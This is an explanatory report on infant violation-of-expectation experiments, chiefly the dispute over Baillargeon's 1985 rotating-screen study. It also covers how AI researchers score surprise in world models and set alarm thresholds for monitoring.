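# Infant surprise experiments and the detection of broken expectations in AI

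## What a broken expectation is and how surprise is measured

A violation-of-expectation (VoE) study compares how an observer responds to two matched events, one that breaks an expectation the observer is thought to have and one that meets it. Developmental psychologists have used the design since 1985 to find out what babies know about the world before they can talk. AI researchers later adopted it, showing a model a video in which, say, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and treating the model's error in predicting the video as surprise. Their interest is partly scientific. It is also practical, because a system that detects when its own expectations fail might be able to raise an alarm when the world around it has changed.

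The violation-of-expectation design was developed to test what babies understand without relying on their motor skills. Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early thinking for much of the twentieth century, observed that infants under eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they cannot represent a hidden object, but they may only lack the motor skill to search for it. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, recount how Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues turned to looking time, which is the number of seconds an infant looks at a display before looking away for a set period, usually two seconds. In their first study, babies looked longer when a rotating screen appeared to pass through a solid box than when the screen stopped.

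### The chain of inference

An observer, whether a baby or a program, expects something, and when an event doesn't match that expectation, the mismatch changes something measurable. The researcher infers the expectation from that change. Because researchers see only the event and the measurement and must infer everything in between, much of the work in this field goes into control conditions.

In a 1993 experiment by Needham and Baillargeon, infants of four and a half months watched a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and the infants looked longer at the floating one. They may have expected it to fall, or they may simply have found a box beside a platform more interesting to look at than a box on top of one. In a control condition, the hand put the box in the same two places but kept hold of it, and the difference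 in looking disappeared, so a preference for one position cannot explain the result.

Margoni and colleagues state openly that they take longer looking, with proper controls, as evidence that infants hold the expectation in question. One of the three, Baillargeon, helped invent the method. They accept that longer looking alone cannot establish this. They use "surprise" to mean the detection of a violation, not a feeling. Babies in these studies rarely make a surprised face and more often go still or look sober.

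The backward step can go wrong in both directions. Equal looking does not prove ignorance. By three and a half months, infants look longer when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen, but they do not look longer when the same happens with a short container until about seven and a half months, or with a short tube until about fourteen. Margoni and colleagues favour the explanation that younger babies know objects keep their height but do not yet register height when they watch something go into a container. Longer looking also does not prove that something impossible happened. Infants of seven and a half months look longer at a box that rests stably on a narrow support under its middle third, although this is physically possible. At that age they seem to follow a cruder rule, that a box needs support under at least half of its base. Surprise measures the gap between an event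 and the observer's model of the world, so an ordinary event can be surprising when the model is wrong.

Surprise also depends on what explanations the observer has available. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window and did not appear in the window. Other infants first saw two such rabbits standing still, one on either side of the screen, and they looked no longer at this event than at an ordinary one. Presumably they worked out that one rabbit had stopped before the window and the other had set off from the far side.

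### How a looking-time session runs

The baby faces a stage or a screen while someone records when the baby is looking. A trial ends when the infant looks away for a set period or when a maximum time runs out, typically 30 to 120 seconds. The test follows an exposure phase, which can be habituation or familiarization. In habituation, the experimenter repeats one event until the infant's looking falls to a set fraction of its first level. A standard rule requires total looking over the last three trials to be no more than half the total over the first three. In familiarization, the experimenter shows the event a fixed number of times. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, gathered 76 studies of infants aged 3 to 12 months, split evenly between the two procedures. Habituation takes longer but gives some protection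 against a familiarity preference, the tendency to keep looking at something already shown, which researchers often attribute to incomplete learning.

The infants then see the test pair, one event that fits the supposed expectation and one that breaks it. Half see the expected event first and half see the unexpected one first, so that boredom or fatigue does not favour either event. This procedure is called counterbalancing. In most of the studies, the experimenters also did not know which condition a baby was in, because someone who knows may unintentionally judge a glance away differently.

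None of this rules out the most obvious rival explanation, perceptual novelty, which is a visible difference from what the infant saw before, whether or not it breaks an expectation. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that an observer detects novelty by checking memory for whether the thing has appeared before, whereas surprise requires comparing a forecast with an outcome. A colleague's face is not novel, for example, but seeing it on a beach abroad can still be a surprise.

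Kunin and colleagues separate the two with a pair of subtractions:

perceptual novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last exposure trial

VoE effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

If a baby looks for 6 seconds at the end of habituation, 8 seconds at the expected event and 11 at the unexpected one, the novelty effect is 2 seconds and the violation-of-expectation (VoE) effect is 3. The 3-second difference isolates the effect of the expectation only if the two test events look about equally new. Some experimenters design the events that way. Others make the expected event look newer, as Gergely and colleagues did in 1995. They habituated one-year-olds to a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, and then removed the barrier. In the test events, the small circle either went straight across, which was a new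 but sensible path, or repeated its old jump with nothing in the way. The infants looked longer at the old jump, whereas a preference for novelty would have led them to look longer at the straight path.

### Three measures of surprise

AI researchers can't time how long a computer model looks at something, so they compute a number from the model, called a surprise score. Here too, the word "surprise" implies no feeling. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) counted 18 definitions in neuroscience and psychology, with no consensus among researchers on which is right. Three matter most for this report.

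Prediction error is the distance between what a model predicted and what then occurred. If ŷ is the prediction and y the outcome, each a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, two common versions are

absolute error = Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

squared error = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

A world model, an AI model that predicts what comes next from what it has observed and sometimes also from an action, yields a prediction error at every step. Researchers often measure this error on the model's internal features instead of on pixels. The measure takes little compute, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose a ball behind a screen comes out on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The single guess that minimises squared error is the average position, in the middle. The error is therefore large when the ball appears on the left, although nothing unusual has happened,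 and would be zero if the ball materialised in the middle.

Surprisal avoids this, because it starts from the probability that the model gave to what occurred:

surprisal = −log₂ P(outcome | what came before)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A certain outcome carries 0 bits, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and an outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, since halving 1 three times gives 1/8. By this measure, the ball on the left scores 1 bit and the ball in the middle scores a very large number of bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that squared error and surprisal rank events in the same order when the forecast is a bell curve with the same fixed spread in every direction. The forecast for the ball doesn't meet that condition because the ball has two possible exits.

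Bayesian surprise asks a different question, namely how far the observation moved the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it over a set of hypotheses h, with P(h) the belief in each before the data d and P(h | d) the belief afterwards:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | d) log₂ [ P(h | d) / P(h) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its value can change when the two distributions are swapped. Modirshanechi and colleagues put them in the opposite order, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

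Random television static shows that surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, take the example from Itti and Baldi. In the version here, with figures chosen only for illustration, static makes each of a screen's 10,000 pixels black or white with equal chance. A viewer switches on the set believing that there is one chance in a thousand of finding static. A single frame is enough to convince the viewer that it is static, because a normal programme would almost never produce such a picture.

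| | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First frame of static | about 10,010 bits | about 10 bits |
| Every later frame | about 10,000 bits | about 0 bits |

The first frame moves the belief in static from 1/1,000 to near certainty, which gives about 10 bits of Bayesian surprise. No one can guess the next pattern of dots, so surprisal stays high at every frame, but the viewer learns nothing from the later patterns. The columns differ by 10,000 bits because, for an observer who updates correctly, surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that remains after the update. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives this identity. An alarm based on surprisal would ring for as long as the static lasted, while one based on Bayesian surprise would ring only at the first frame.

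Itti and Baldi argue that an event very improbable under every hypothesis carries little Bayesian surprise, because it does nothing to discriminate between them. If an outlier detector reacts to such an event, they count the reaction as a false positive. But a monitor that ignores these events could miss a real change, because an event that fits none of the available hypotheses may also mean that the world has changed in a way none of them covers.

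Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that detecting change requires comparing how probable an observation is under the observer's starting belief with how probable it is under their current belief. A high ratio of the first to the second suggests that what the observer has learned no longer applies. For the thousandth frame of static, the ratio is about 1/1,000, which gives no sign of change despite the 10,000 bits of surprisal. If the news came back on, the ratio would rise sharply. This measure, too, can only detect changes that the starting belief gave some chance of happening.

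Human data do not settle which score is best. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72 per cent of their gaze shifts went to places with more Bayesian surprise than average. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze better than five rival measures, including motion and contrast. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability well and Bayesian surprise did much worse, even though the two scores usually rose and fell together within a sequence. Where people look and what they call unpredictable are different responses, and possibly no single score explains both.

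The term "Bayesian surprise" can also refer to different quantities. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) computes it inside DreamerV3, a world model for training agents, as the divergence between the model's estimate of the current state after an observation and its forecast of that state beforehand. Both are beliefs about the scene at one moment, whereas the television viewer's beliefs are about whether the set is showing static. The score rose as the researchers added noise to the sensors of simulated vehicles and robots. Unlike the television viewer's surprise, it does not settle, and the paper treats a persistently high score as a sign of noise.

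### Paired tests and fixed thresholds

Infant studies always test whether babies look longer at one event than at a matched one. The AI counterpart is the paired test, which checks only which of two matched events gets the higher surprise score, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Pairing is good experimental practice because anything the two events share, such as clutter or poor light, cancels out.

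Outside the laboratory, a monitor has no matched event to compare with the one it observes, so it needs a fixed threshold, a cut-off set in advance above which a single event raises an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues use one for agents with a single sensor. When the error in the world model's reconstruction of an image reaches the threshold, the agent discards the image and acts on the model's forecast instead. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe monitors for deployed AI systems that also raise an alarm when a running signal of risk passes a threshold.

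A model can give the impossible version of every scene a higher surprise score than the normal version and still be mediocre at detecting impossible events with a single threshold. Suppose a quiet room scores 2 when all is normal and 3 when an object vanishes, while a busy street scores 10 when all is normal and 11 when an object vanishes. The impossible version scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold of 2.5 flags the normal street, and a threshold of 10.5 misses the vanishing object in the room.

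The hit rate is the share of violations that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary events that do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of ordinary events that raise no alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50 per cent. Both thresholds in the example give a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent.

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary event, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. This is harder than a paired test because the ordinary event can come from any scene. In the example, the area is 0.75 because the vanishing in the quiet room scores below the ordinary street.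 The area summarizes performance across all thresholds, but someone running a monitor has to pick one before the events arrive.

The rarer real violations are, the lower the false alarm rate must be. If a monitor with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent checked a million events, of which 100 were real violations, it would detect 90 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real, even though its balanced accuracy would be 94.5 per cent.

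## The rotating-screen experiment and the dispute over it

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) introduced the violation-of-expectation method in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. They showed each of 21 infants both a possible and an impossible event with a rotating screen, and concluded from the difference in looking that five-month-olds know a hidden object still exists. Critics have since attacked almost every part of the design, so the dispute gives a good idea of how much a single laboratory can establish with a few dozen infants.

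### The 1985 experiment

Piaget held that, for a young infant, an object ceases to exist when it goes out of sight and exists again when it reappears. He did notice some behaviour that seems to suggest otherwise, such as infants who lose sight of a moving object looking for it further along its path, but he thought they were only continuing what they were already doing. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore wanted a test in which the infant had nothing to reach for and no action to continue.

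Their indirect solution was to make a visible object appear to move through the space where a hidden object stood. Only an observer who believes both that the hidden object is still there and that one solid object cannot pass through another has reason to find this odd. Longer looking would therefore be evidence for both beliefs.

The apparatus was a small stage with a wooden screen on hinges. The screen began flat on the floor, toward the infant, and swung up and away like a drawbridge. During habituation the infants watched it swing through 180 degrees, until it lay flat on the far side, and back again, with nothing in its way. They took 7.35 trials on average to reach the habituation criterion, and only one infant failed to reach it within 14 trials. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, gave the infant two three-second views of it, and alternated two test events,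 showing each up to three times:

- In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back.
- In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and carried on to 180 degrees as though the box were gone. It then came back and uncovered the box, still standing in the same place.

The impossible event used a one-way mirror between two stages, identical except that the second had no box. When the screen on the first stage touched the box, an experimenter switched the lights so that the infant saw the second stage, where a colleague lowered an identical screen. To an adult, the switch looked like a brief flicker. The habituation event included the same switch, so the flicker was not new at the test. Two observers, who could not see the stage and did not know the order of events, recorded when the infant was looking.

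The impossible event repeated the 180-degree swing from the habituation phase, while the possible event showed a new 120-degree swing. Baillargeon and colleagues chose this arrangement so that novelty and surprise would draw infants to different events. An infant who did not believe the box was still there would have only the screen's movement to go by, so a preference for novelty would make that infant look longer at the possible event. A preference for the impossible event would have to overcome this effect. The argument assumes that infants prefer novelty after habituation, and critics later mainly challenged that assumption.

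The infants looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004), about 25 seconds compared with 14 according to the figures the critics later used. The preference held on all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first.

To check whether infants simply prefer a longer swing, the researchers ran a control experiment with 22 other infants. The box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, so neither movement was impossible. These infants showed no overall preference. On the first pair of trials, however, those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it, while those who saw the 120-degree swing first looked equally at both. So the longer swing did attract infants somewhat, at least when it came first.

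### 83 degrees of freedom from 21 infants

An F ratio compares the variation associated with the event to the leftover variation, called error. The second number reported with it, the error degrees of freedom, is roughly how many independent pieces of information the error estimate is based on. Eighty-three is a strangely high number for 21 infants.

The number comes from counting looks. Twenty-one infants with six test trials each would give 126 looks, but four infants contributed only two pairs of trials and one contributed a single pair, which leaves 114. Subtracting 1 for the overall average, 20 for differences between infants in how long they look in general, and 10 for the effects of event, trial, order and their combinations leaves 83.

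*Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* (Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues, 2000) objects that the analysis treats three pairs of looks from one infant as if they were as informative as one pair from each of three infants. A baby who happens to like the long swing will look longer at it all three times, and the analysis counts this as three confirmations. To generalize about infants, a researcher needs to know how much the difference in looking time between the two events varies from infant to infant, and 21 infants give about 20 degrees of freedom for estimating that.

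The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the two events really had the same effect. If F stayed at 13.66, using 20 degrees of freedom would raise p from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, which is still small. More seriously, F would also change, because its denominator would be a different error term. With 20 degrees of freedom, F has to exceed about 4.35 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, so the result would still pass unless the proper error term were more than three times as large as the one Baillargeon and colleagues used. Their article does not give each infant's looking times, so readers cannot check this. The difference was probably not due to chance alone, but a p-value of 0.0004 makes it look more certain than it is.

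### The 1987 study of younger infants

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger babies and an improved apparatus. A platform now lowered the box out of the way while the screen hid it, which removed the need for mirrors. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 112 degrees. The control group saw the same two screen movements with no box, because a box at the side might have distracted the infants from the screen.

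Twenty-four infants aged about four and a half months took part in the first experiment, half in each group. Those who saw the box looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. Those who saw no box looked at the 180-degree swing for 15.1 seconds and at the 112-degree swing for 16.2. The box therefore affected which movement held their attention, and this interaction was statistically significant, F(1,126) = 8.50. These degrees of freedom have the same problem as those in 1985.

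Forty infants between three and a half and four months showed no overall preference. Baillargeon then noticed that the group seemed to be a mixture of fast and slow habituators. Of the 20 infants who saw the box, nine had met the habituation criterion within six or seven trials. These fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and at the possible one for 14.7. The 11 slow habituators looked for 23.5 and 27.7 seconds respectively, a difference that was not significant.

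Splitting a sample after seeing the results is risky, because almost any sample with no overall effect contains some subgroup that shows one. Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, and applied the same split. The 12 fast habituators again looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one (22.0 seconds against 14.2), and the 12 slow habituators again did not (23.2 against 26.4). This replication makes the split much more believable, although the groups are tiny. The split also narrows the conclusion, because only some infants at this age gave evidence of remembering the hidden object.

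### Preference for more motion

Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*, proposed that infants prefer whichever screen moves more. They left out habituation and still found that infants looked longer at the impossible event. When they removed the box, so that neither event was impossible, infants still looked longer at the 180-degree rotation than at the 112-degree one. Impossibility is therefore not needed to explain the preference.

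This conflicts with Baillargeon's control groups, which showed no overall preference for the longer swing. Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues suggest that all the control infants had been habituated to the 180-degree swing, and boredom may have cancelled an initial preference for it. That may be right, but the infants who saw the box in the screen's path had been through the same habituation, so boredom should have cancelled their preference too. In the 1987 study, the two groups saw the same movements with the same timing, and only the group with a box showed a preference. A preference for motion can explain this difference only if a box in the path somehow strengthens that preference.

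Rivera and colleagues found the preference only among infants who saw the 180-degree swing first. Baillargeon had found a similar pattern in 1987. Infants who saw the longer swing first looked at it for 24.2 seconds and at the shorter one for 14.5, whereas infants who saw the shorter swing first looked about equally at the two (20.2 and 19.7 seconds). Baillargeon wrote that such order effects are common in infancy research and "of little theoretical interest". Her critics replied that only half the infants who saw the box had shown the claimed effect.

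The critics' version overstates the problem, because those averages combine infants who saw the box with infants who did not. If order shifted looking by the same amount in both groups, infants who saw the box and began with the possible event would still have looked about 7 seconds longer at the impossible one. However, the effect is not robust, because it depends so heavily on which event comes first.

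Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues also found a difference in timing. In the 1985 study, infants could see the box for about 2 seconds in each cycle of the screen, but a cycle lasted 12 seconds in the impossible event and only 8 in the possible one. Perhaps infants just watched each event until they had seen enough of the new box. This fits the 1985 averages quite well, since infants watched the impossible event for 25 seconds and the possible one for 14, and so saw the box for about 4 seconds in each. It does not fit the 1987 study, in which Baillargeon made the cycles nearly equal and infants saw the box for about 50% longer during the impossible event.

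### Preference for the familiar

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) made the most thorough challenge in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* They argued that infants who have not finished taking in the 180-degree swing will want to keep watching it. The impossible event contains that swing, so they will look longer at that event without noticing anything wrong.

Their model makes the argument exact. It treats looking time as a general level, L, plus or minus three terms:

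looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

CS is the effect of a change in the screen's movement. It is added if the movement differs from that in habituation and subtracted if it is the same. CB works the same way for the presence or absence of the box. A positive value of either means the infant prefers novelty, and a negative value means the infant prefers the familiar. P is the effect of impossibility, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one.

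After habituation to the 180-degree swing with no box, as in 1985, the model gives

impossible event = L − CS + CB + P

possible event = L + CS + CB − P

impossible − possible = 2P − 2CS

The difference in 1985 was about 10.7 seconds. Baillargeon's interpretation, in which P is 5.3 seconds and CS is zero, accounts for this difference. So does a P of zero with a CS of −5.3 seconds, in which case the infants only prefer the familiar swing and know nothing about solid objects. The 1985 test events alone are not enough to distinguish between the two interpretations.

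The control group, which saw no box, can help estimate CS, though. Neither event was impossible for these infants and only the screen's movement differed, so the model gives a difference of −2CS. A CS of −5.3 seconds would have made them look 10.7 seconds longer at the 180-degree swing. In 1987 they looked at it for 1.1 seconds less, which makes CS about +0.6. If CS was the same in the group that saw the box, the 11.5-second difference there gives a P of about 6.3 seconds. The critics' own equation, applied to Baillargeon's 1987 averages, therefore supports her reading. This result is based on 12 infants in each group and assumes that a box in the path doesn't alter how infants respond to the screen.

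Bogartz and colleagues collected new data instead. In their first experiment, they habituated 36 infants aged five and a half months to one of three events, 12 infants to each, and then showed every infant four test events once each. Pairing each habituation event with each test event separates the effect of the event itself from the effect of its familiarity, and researchers have since applied the same logic to AI models. The average looking times in seconds were as follows:

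| Habituation event | Test: 180°, no box | Test: 120°, box | Test: 180°, box (impossible) | Test: 120°, no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180°, no box | 11.04 | 18.71 | 13.89 | 14.21 |
| 120°, box | 20.35 | 10.39 | 18.86 | 16.44 |
| 180°, box (impossible) | 13.33 | 17.60 | 12.09 | 20.11 |

Infants looked least when nothing had changed since habituation and most when both the screen's movement and the box had changed. Adding the impossibility term to the model barely improved its fit, F(1,104) = 0.0097, p = 0.92. This test also has more than a hundred degrees of freedom from only a few dozen infants, although such pooling is less of a concern when the result is null.

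Reversing the order of the events also changed the looking times in the table very little. Infants looked for 18.86 seconds at the impossible event after the 120-degree event with a box, and for 17.60 seconds at the 120-degree event after the impossible one. For the impossible event and the 180-degree swing alone, the corresponding times were 13.89 and 13.33 seconds. If impossibility held their attention, the first time in each pair should be clearly longer. It is longer by about 0.9 seconds on average, a small fraction of the difference in 1985.

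The infants also took no longer to habituate to the impossible event. They needed 6.75 trials, compared with 7.50 and 7.58 for the other two events, and looked for less time in total. Bogartz and colleagues ask why an event would surprise infants at the test but not when they first see it.

### What 12 infants can rule out

The top row of the table is the closest match to the original experiment. After habituation to the 180-degree swing alone, infants looked longer at the possible event (18.71 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.89 seconds). This is the reverse of the 1985 result, but the difference was not significant.

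With only 12 infants, that is weak evidence. A comparison of two looks from each of 12 infants has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference only if the average difference is about nine-tenths of its standard deviation across infants. With an illustrative standard deviation of 12 seconds, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7.6 seconds either way, so the true difference could lie anywhere from 12 seconds in favour of the possible event to 3 seconds in favour of the impossible one. The comparison would rule out a difference as large as the one in 1985, but not a small one in the same direction. Nor would it rule out surprise masked by a preference for the novel swing, since the difference depends on P minus CS. Only larger samples, or results pooled from many laboratories, can narrow this range.

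The test of the impossibility term does better because it uses all 36 infants. But it assumes impossibility has the same effect in every group, and one group had just watched the screen pass through the box repeatedly over about seven habituation trials. If those infants were ever surprised, their surprise may well have faded by then.

The procedure also made the original effect harder to detect. The first test trial always showed a different swing from the one in habituation, so no infant habituated to the 180-degree swing saw the impossible event first. In 1987 the preference for the longer swing came mostly from infants who saw it first. Bogartz and colleagues adjusted for trial number in their model, but that cannot show how infants would have responded to the impossible event if it had come first.

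They explained the top row by dividing its 12 infants into seven who preferred the novel swing and five who preferred the familiar one. The five looked longer at the impossible event, as in 1985, and the seven looked longer at the possible one. But the division is partly circular, because they sorted infants by how long they looked at those same test events. A baby who stared at the impossible event because it was impossible would have been counted as having a "familiarity preference".

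### Incomplete habituation

Their second experiment is more convincing because they created the preferences instead of inferring them. Fifty-two infants of the same age saw either the 180-degree or the 120-degree swing, without a box, for either three or seven familiarization trials. They then saw all four test events in random order. After three trials, infants looked longer at the swing they had already seen, and CS averaged −3.44 seconds for the 180-degree groups and −4.27 for the 120-degree groups. After seven trials, the averages were 0.61 and 3.83. The effect of the number of trials was large, F(1,48) = 26.99.

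Infants who had seen the 180-degree swing three times looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had seen it seven times looked longer at the possible one. This reversal shows that a preference for the familiar swing can produce the 1985 pattern. It does not rule out an effect of impossibility, because the model that Bogartz and colleagues fitted to these data had no impossibility term.

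In another study published in 2000, Schilling found the same reversal in four-month-olds, with a familiarity preference after seven trials and a novelty preference after 12. Younger infants generally need more exposure before they turn to what is new. He also familiarized infants with the shorter swing, the one in the possible event, and they looked longer at the possible event. A familiarity preference would produce this result, but surprise would make infants look longer at the impossible event.

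Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, used computer-animated versions of the events. They habituated 48 infants to one of four displays, allowing up to 20 trials, and tested them on all four. The infants generally looked longer at perceptually novel events and showed no sign of responding to impossibility. The exceptions were infants who never reached the habituation criterion, who looked longer at the 180-degree swings, including the impossible one. Cashon and Cohen took this as a familiarity preference. About 30 per cent of the three-and-a-half-month-olds in Baillargeon's 1987 experiments had also failed to reach the criterion, so her critics had reason to suspect incomplete habituation there.

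But incomplete habituation fits the details of the 1987 results badly. If it explained them, the slow habituators should have preferred the familiar swing and so looked longer at the impossible event. Instead, the fast habituators did, in two separate samples. A critic could reply that the fast habituators had seen less, since in the first sample they looked for a total of 181 seconds during habituation, compared with 255 for the slow habituators. But if either group can be counted as less familiarized, the explanation is hard to refute, and its fit with the results is weaker evidence for it.

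The 1985 study raises a similar difficulty, because its infants had more than seven habituation trials on average, and seven were enough to end the familiarity preference in infants of about the same age in the second experiment by Bogartz and colleagues. This comparison is rough, since the trials differed in length and procedure. Incomplete habituation fits the four-and-a-half-month-olds in the 1987 study better. They had fewer than seven trials on average, close to the number after which Schilling's infants still preferred the familiar swing.

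Cashon and Cohen's infants were eight months old, which is also a reason for caution, because even Piaget credited infants near that age with some grasp of hidden objects. If they respond only to novelty in this procedure, then a failure to respond to impossibility is weak evidence that younger infants lack that knowledge.

### Baillargeon's replies

Baillargeon (1999), in *Young infants' expectations about hidden objects*, had already answered three broad challenges to the view that infants represent and reason about hidden objects. The next year she responded directly to the new screen experiments, and Bogartz and colleagues replied to her in the same journal issue, quoting or summarising her main points.

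On the crossed design, she argued that habituating infants to an impossible event confuses them. Bogartz and colleagues objected that confusion should change looking during habituation, which it did not clearly do, and that she gave no reason why the event should confuse infants at first and surprise them later. Richard Aslin, another commentator, put the point better. He argued that an experiment that begins by showing infants impossible events tests whether brief exposure can override what they have learned from ordinary life, not whether they have learned it. The objection applies to only one of the three groups in the first experiment.

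She also denied that anyone had shown her findings to be unrepeatable. None of the new studies had reproduced her procedure, and the first experiment by Bogartz and colleagues showed each infant each test event only once, whereas she had shown it three or four times. She thought 20 habituation trials "a staggering number to use with older infants" and suspected that the animated displays were too poor for infants to interpret. Her critics answered that other studies had used as many trials, that she accepted evidence from another study with animated events, and that all three of their laboratories had found her result when infants were under-familiarized. The last answer, which is the important one, makes an exact replication less necessary for showing that familiarity can matter, but it cannot show that familiarity affected the results in her own laboratory.

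Her broadest reply was that many studies with different events pointed to the same conclusion, and that one explanation for all of them is simpler than a separate perceptual account for each. Her critics replied that her explanation also changes from study to study, because each event requires a different piece of knowledge. They had also begun to re-examine the other studies. In 1997 Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker applied the crossed design to the tall-rabbit experiment and found no sign that impossibility affected how long infants looked. Still, the appeal to many studies has some force. A familiarity preference can mimic surprise only where the impossible event happens to contain the more familiar features, and that would have to be true in each experiment.

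The most consequential reply concerned habituation itself. In a footnote to the 1987 study, Baillargeon had wondered whether habituation was necessary, since its main purpose was to get infants used to an unusual movement. By 2000 she held that it was not essential and that too much could be "counterproductive". In work she published with Kotovsky and Needham in 1995, infants of six and a half months preferred the impossible event after one habituation trial but not after several. The critics read this as another case of a familiarity preference that fades with exposure, and the result fits either view. They also saw a contradiction, because if infants need no preparation, they should look longer at the impossible event during habituation too, and in the crossed designs they had not.

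Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004), in *Young infants' reasoning about hidden objects*, tested the idea by giving four-month-olds test trials only, with no preparatory phase. The infants looked longer when a wide object became fully hidden behind a narrow occluder in one experiment and inside a narrow container in another. Control conditions supported the interpretation that the infants were responding to the mismatch in width. Bremner and colleagues, who study whether infants notice an obstacle in an object's path, cite the work as evidence that infants seem to respond to impossible events without any familiarization.

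### Which rival explanations survive

The 2004 experiments are strong evidence against the claim that longer looking at impossible events is always a by-product of habituation. The infants had no habituation or familiarization trials, so their longer looking could not have come from incomplete habituation or from a preference for the familiar or the new created by those trials. Neither explanation can therefore account for violation-of-expectation results in general.

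Familiarity may still explain some of the rotating-screen results. Wang and colleagues used different events, so their finding about wide objects and narrow containers does not explain how infants responded to the screen in 1985. The experiments with three and seven trials show that familiarity can produce the original pattern. But the results from the 1987 control group without a box and from the fast habituators together make it unlikely that familiarity explains everything Baillargeon found with the screen. Groups of 9 to 12 infants are too small to settle the question.

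The motion preference, by contrast, never depended on habituation. Rivera and colleagues had already run the screen experiment with test trials only, and they found that infants looked longer at the bigger swing with and without a box. Dropping habituation worked for the experiments with objects and containers, but it does not work for the rotating screen, because motion can still explain the preference. When infants are habituated first, the 1987 control group counts against motion, but only if we assume that the box and the swing have separate effects.

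A third explanation fits the control groups better than either of the others. Meltzoff and Moore (1998) suggested that infants remember the box in its place and notice when that place is visibly empty. In the impossible event, the screen lies flat where the box had been, so the view no longer matches the memory, whereas in the possible event the infant never sees the empty place. The control groups had either no box to remember or a box at the side that stayed in view throughout. The account therefore predicts longer looking only in the condition where Baillargeon found it.

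Bogartz and colleagues objected that this explanation is incomplete because it gives no role to the number of familiarization trials or the kind of swing, and Meltzoff agreed that it had not anticipated such large effects. It is also harder to apply to a wide object behind a narrow occluder, where the infant has to work out from the object's width that part of it should still be visible. Researchers also disagree about the wider literature, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024) describes the mental processes behind longer looking as "hotly debated". Neither the 1985 nor the 1987 rotating-screen experiment can distinguish a memory of where the box stood from a belief that it is still there.

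## Meta-analyses and multi-laboratory replications

Groups of 9 to 12 infants were too small to settle the argument over the rotating screen, and most other violation-of-expectation (VoE) studies are not much larger. Researchers can get more data by pooling old studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the precise ones, or by running the same new experiment in many laboratories. Meta-analyses show that infants tend to look longer at unexpected events, though by a small margin. Large multi-laboratory experiments have failed to reproduce some well-known findings, but they tested what infants understand about other people, and the largest did not measure how long infants look at unexpected events.

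### The average effect across 76 studies

Kunin and colleagues screened 2,798 records and kept 33 papers, five of them unpublished. These papers contain 76 studies with a total of 1,899 infants. The studies tested infants' basic expectations about objects (for example, that an unsupported ball will fall) or about agents (for example, that someone will take an efficient route to a goal).

For each study, the perceptual novelty effect was the average looking time on the first expected test event minus that on the last exposure trial. The VoE effect was the average looking time on the first unexpected event minus that on the first expected one. The VoE effect is probably a conservative measure of surprise, because the expected event is also new to the infants, sometimes more so than the unexpected one.

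On average, the novelty effect was 1.7 seconds and the VoE effect was 2.1 seconds. To compare studies with different displays, Kunin and colleagues also converted the differences to a common unit:

standardized mean difference = difference in average looking time ÷ standard deviation of looking times

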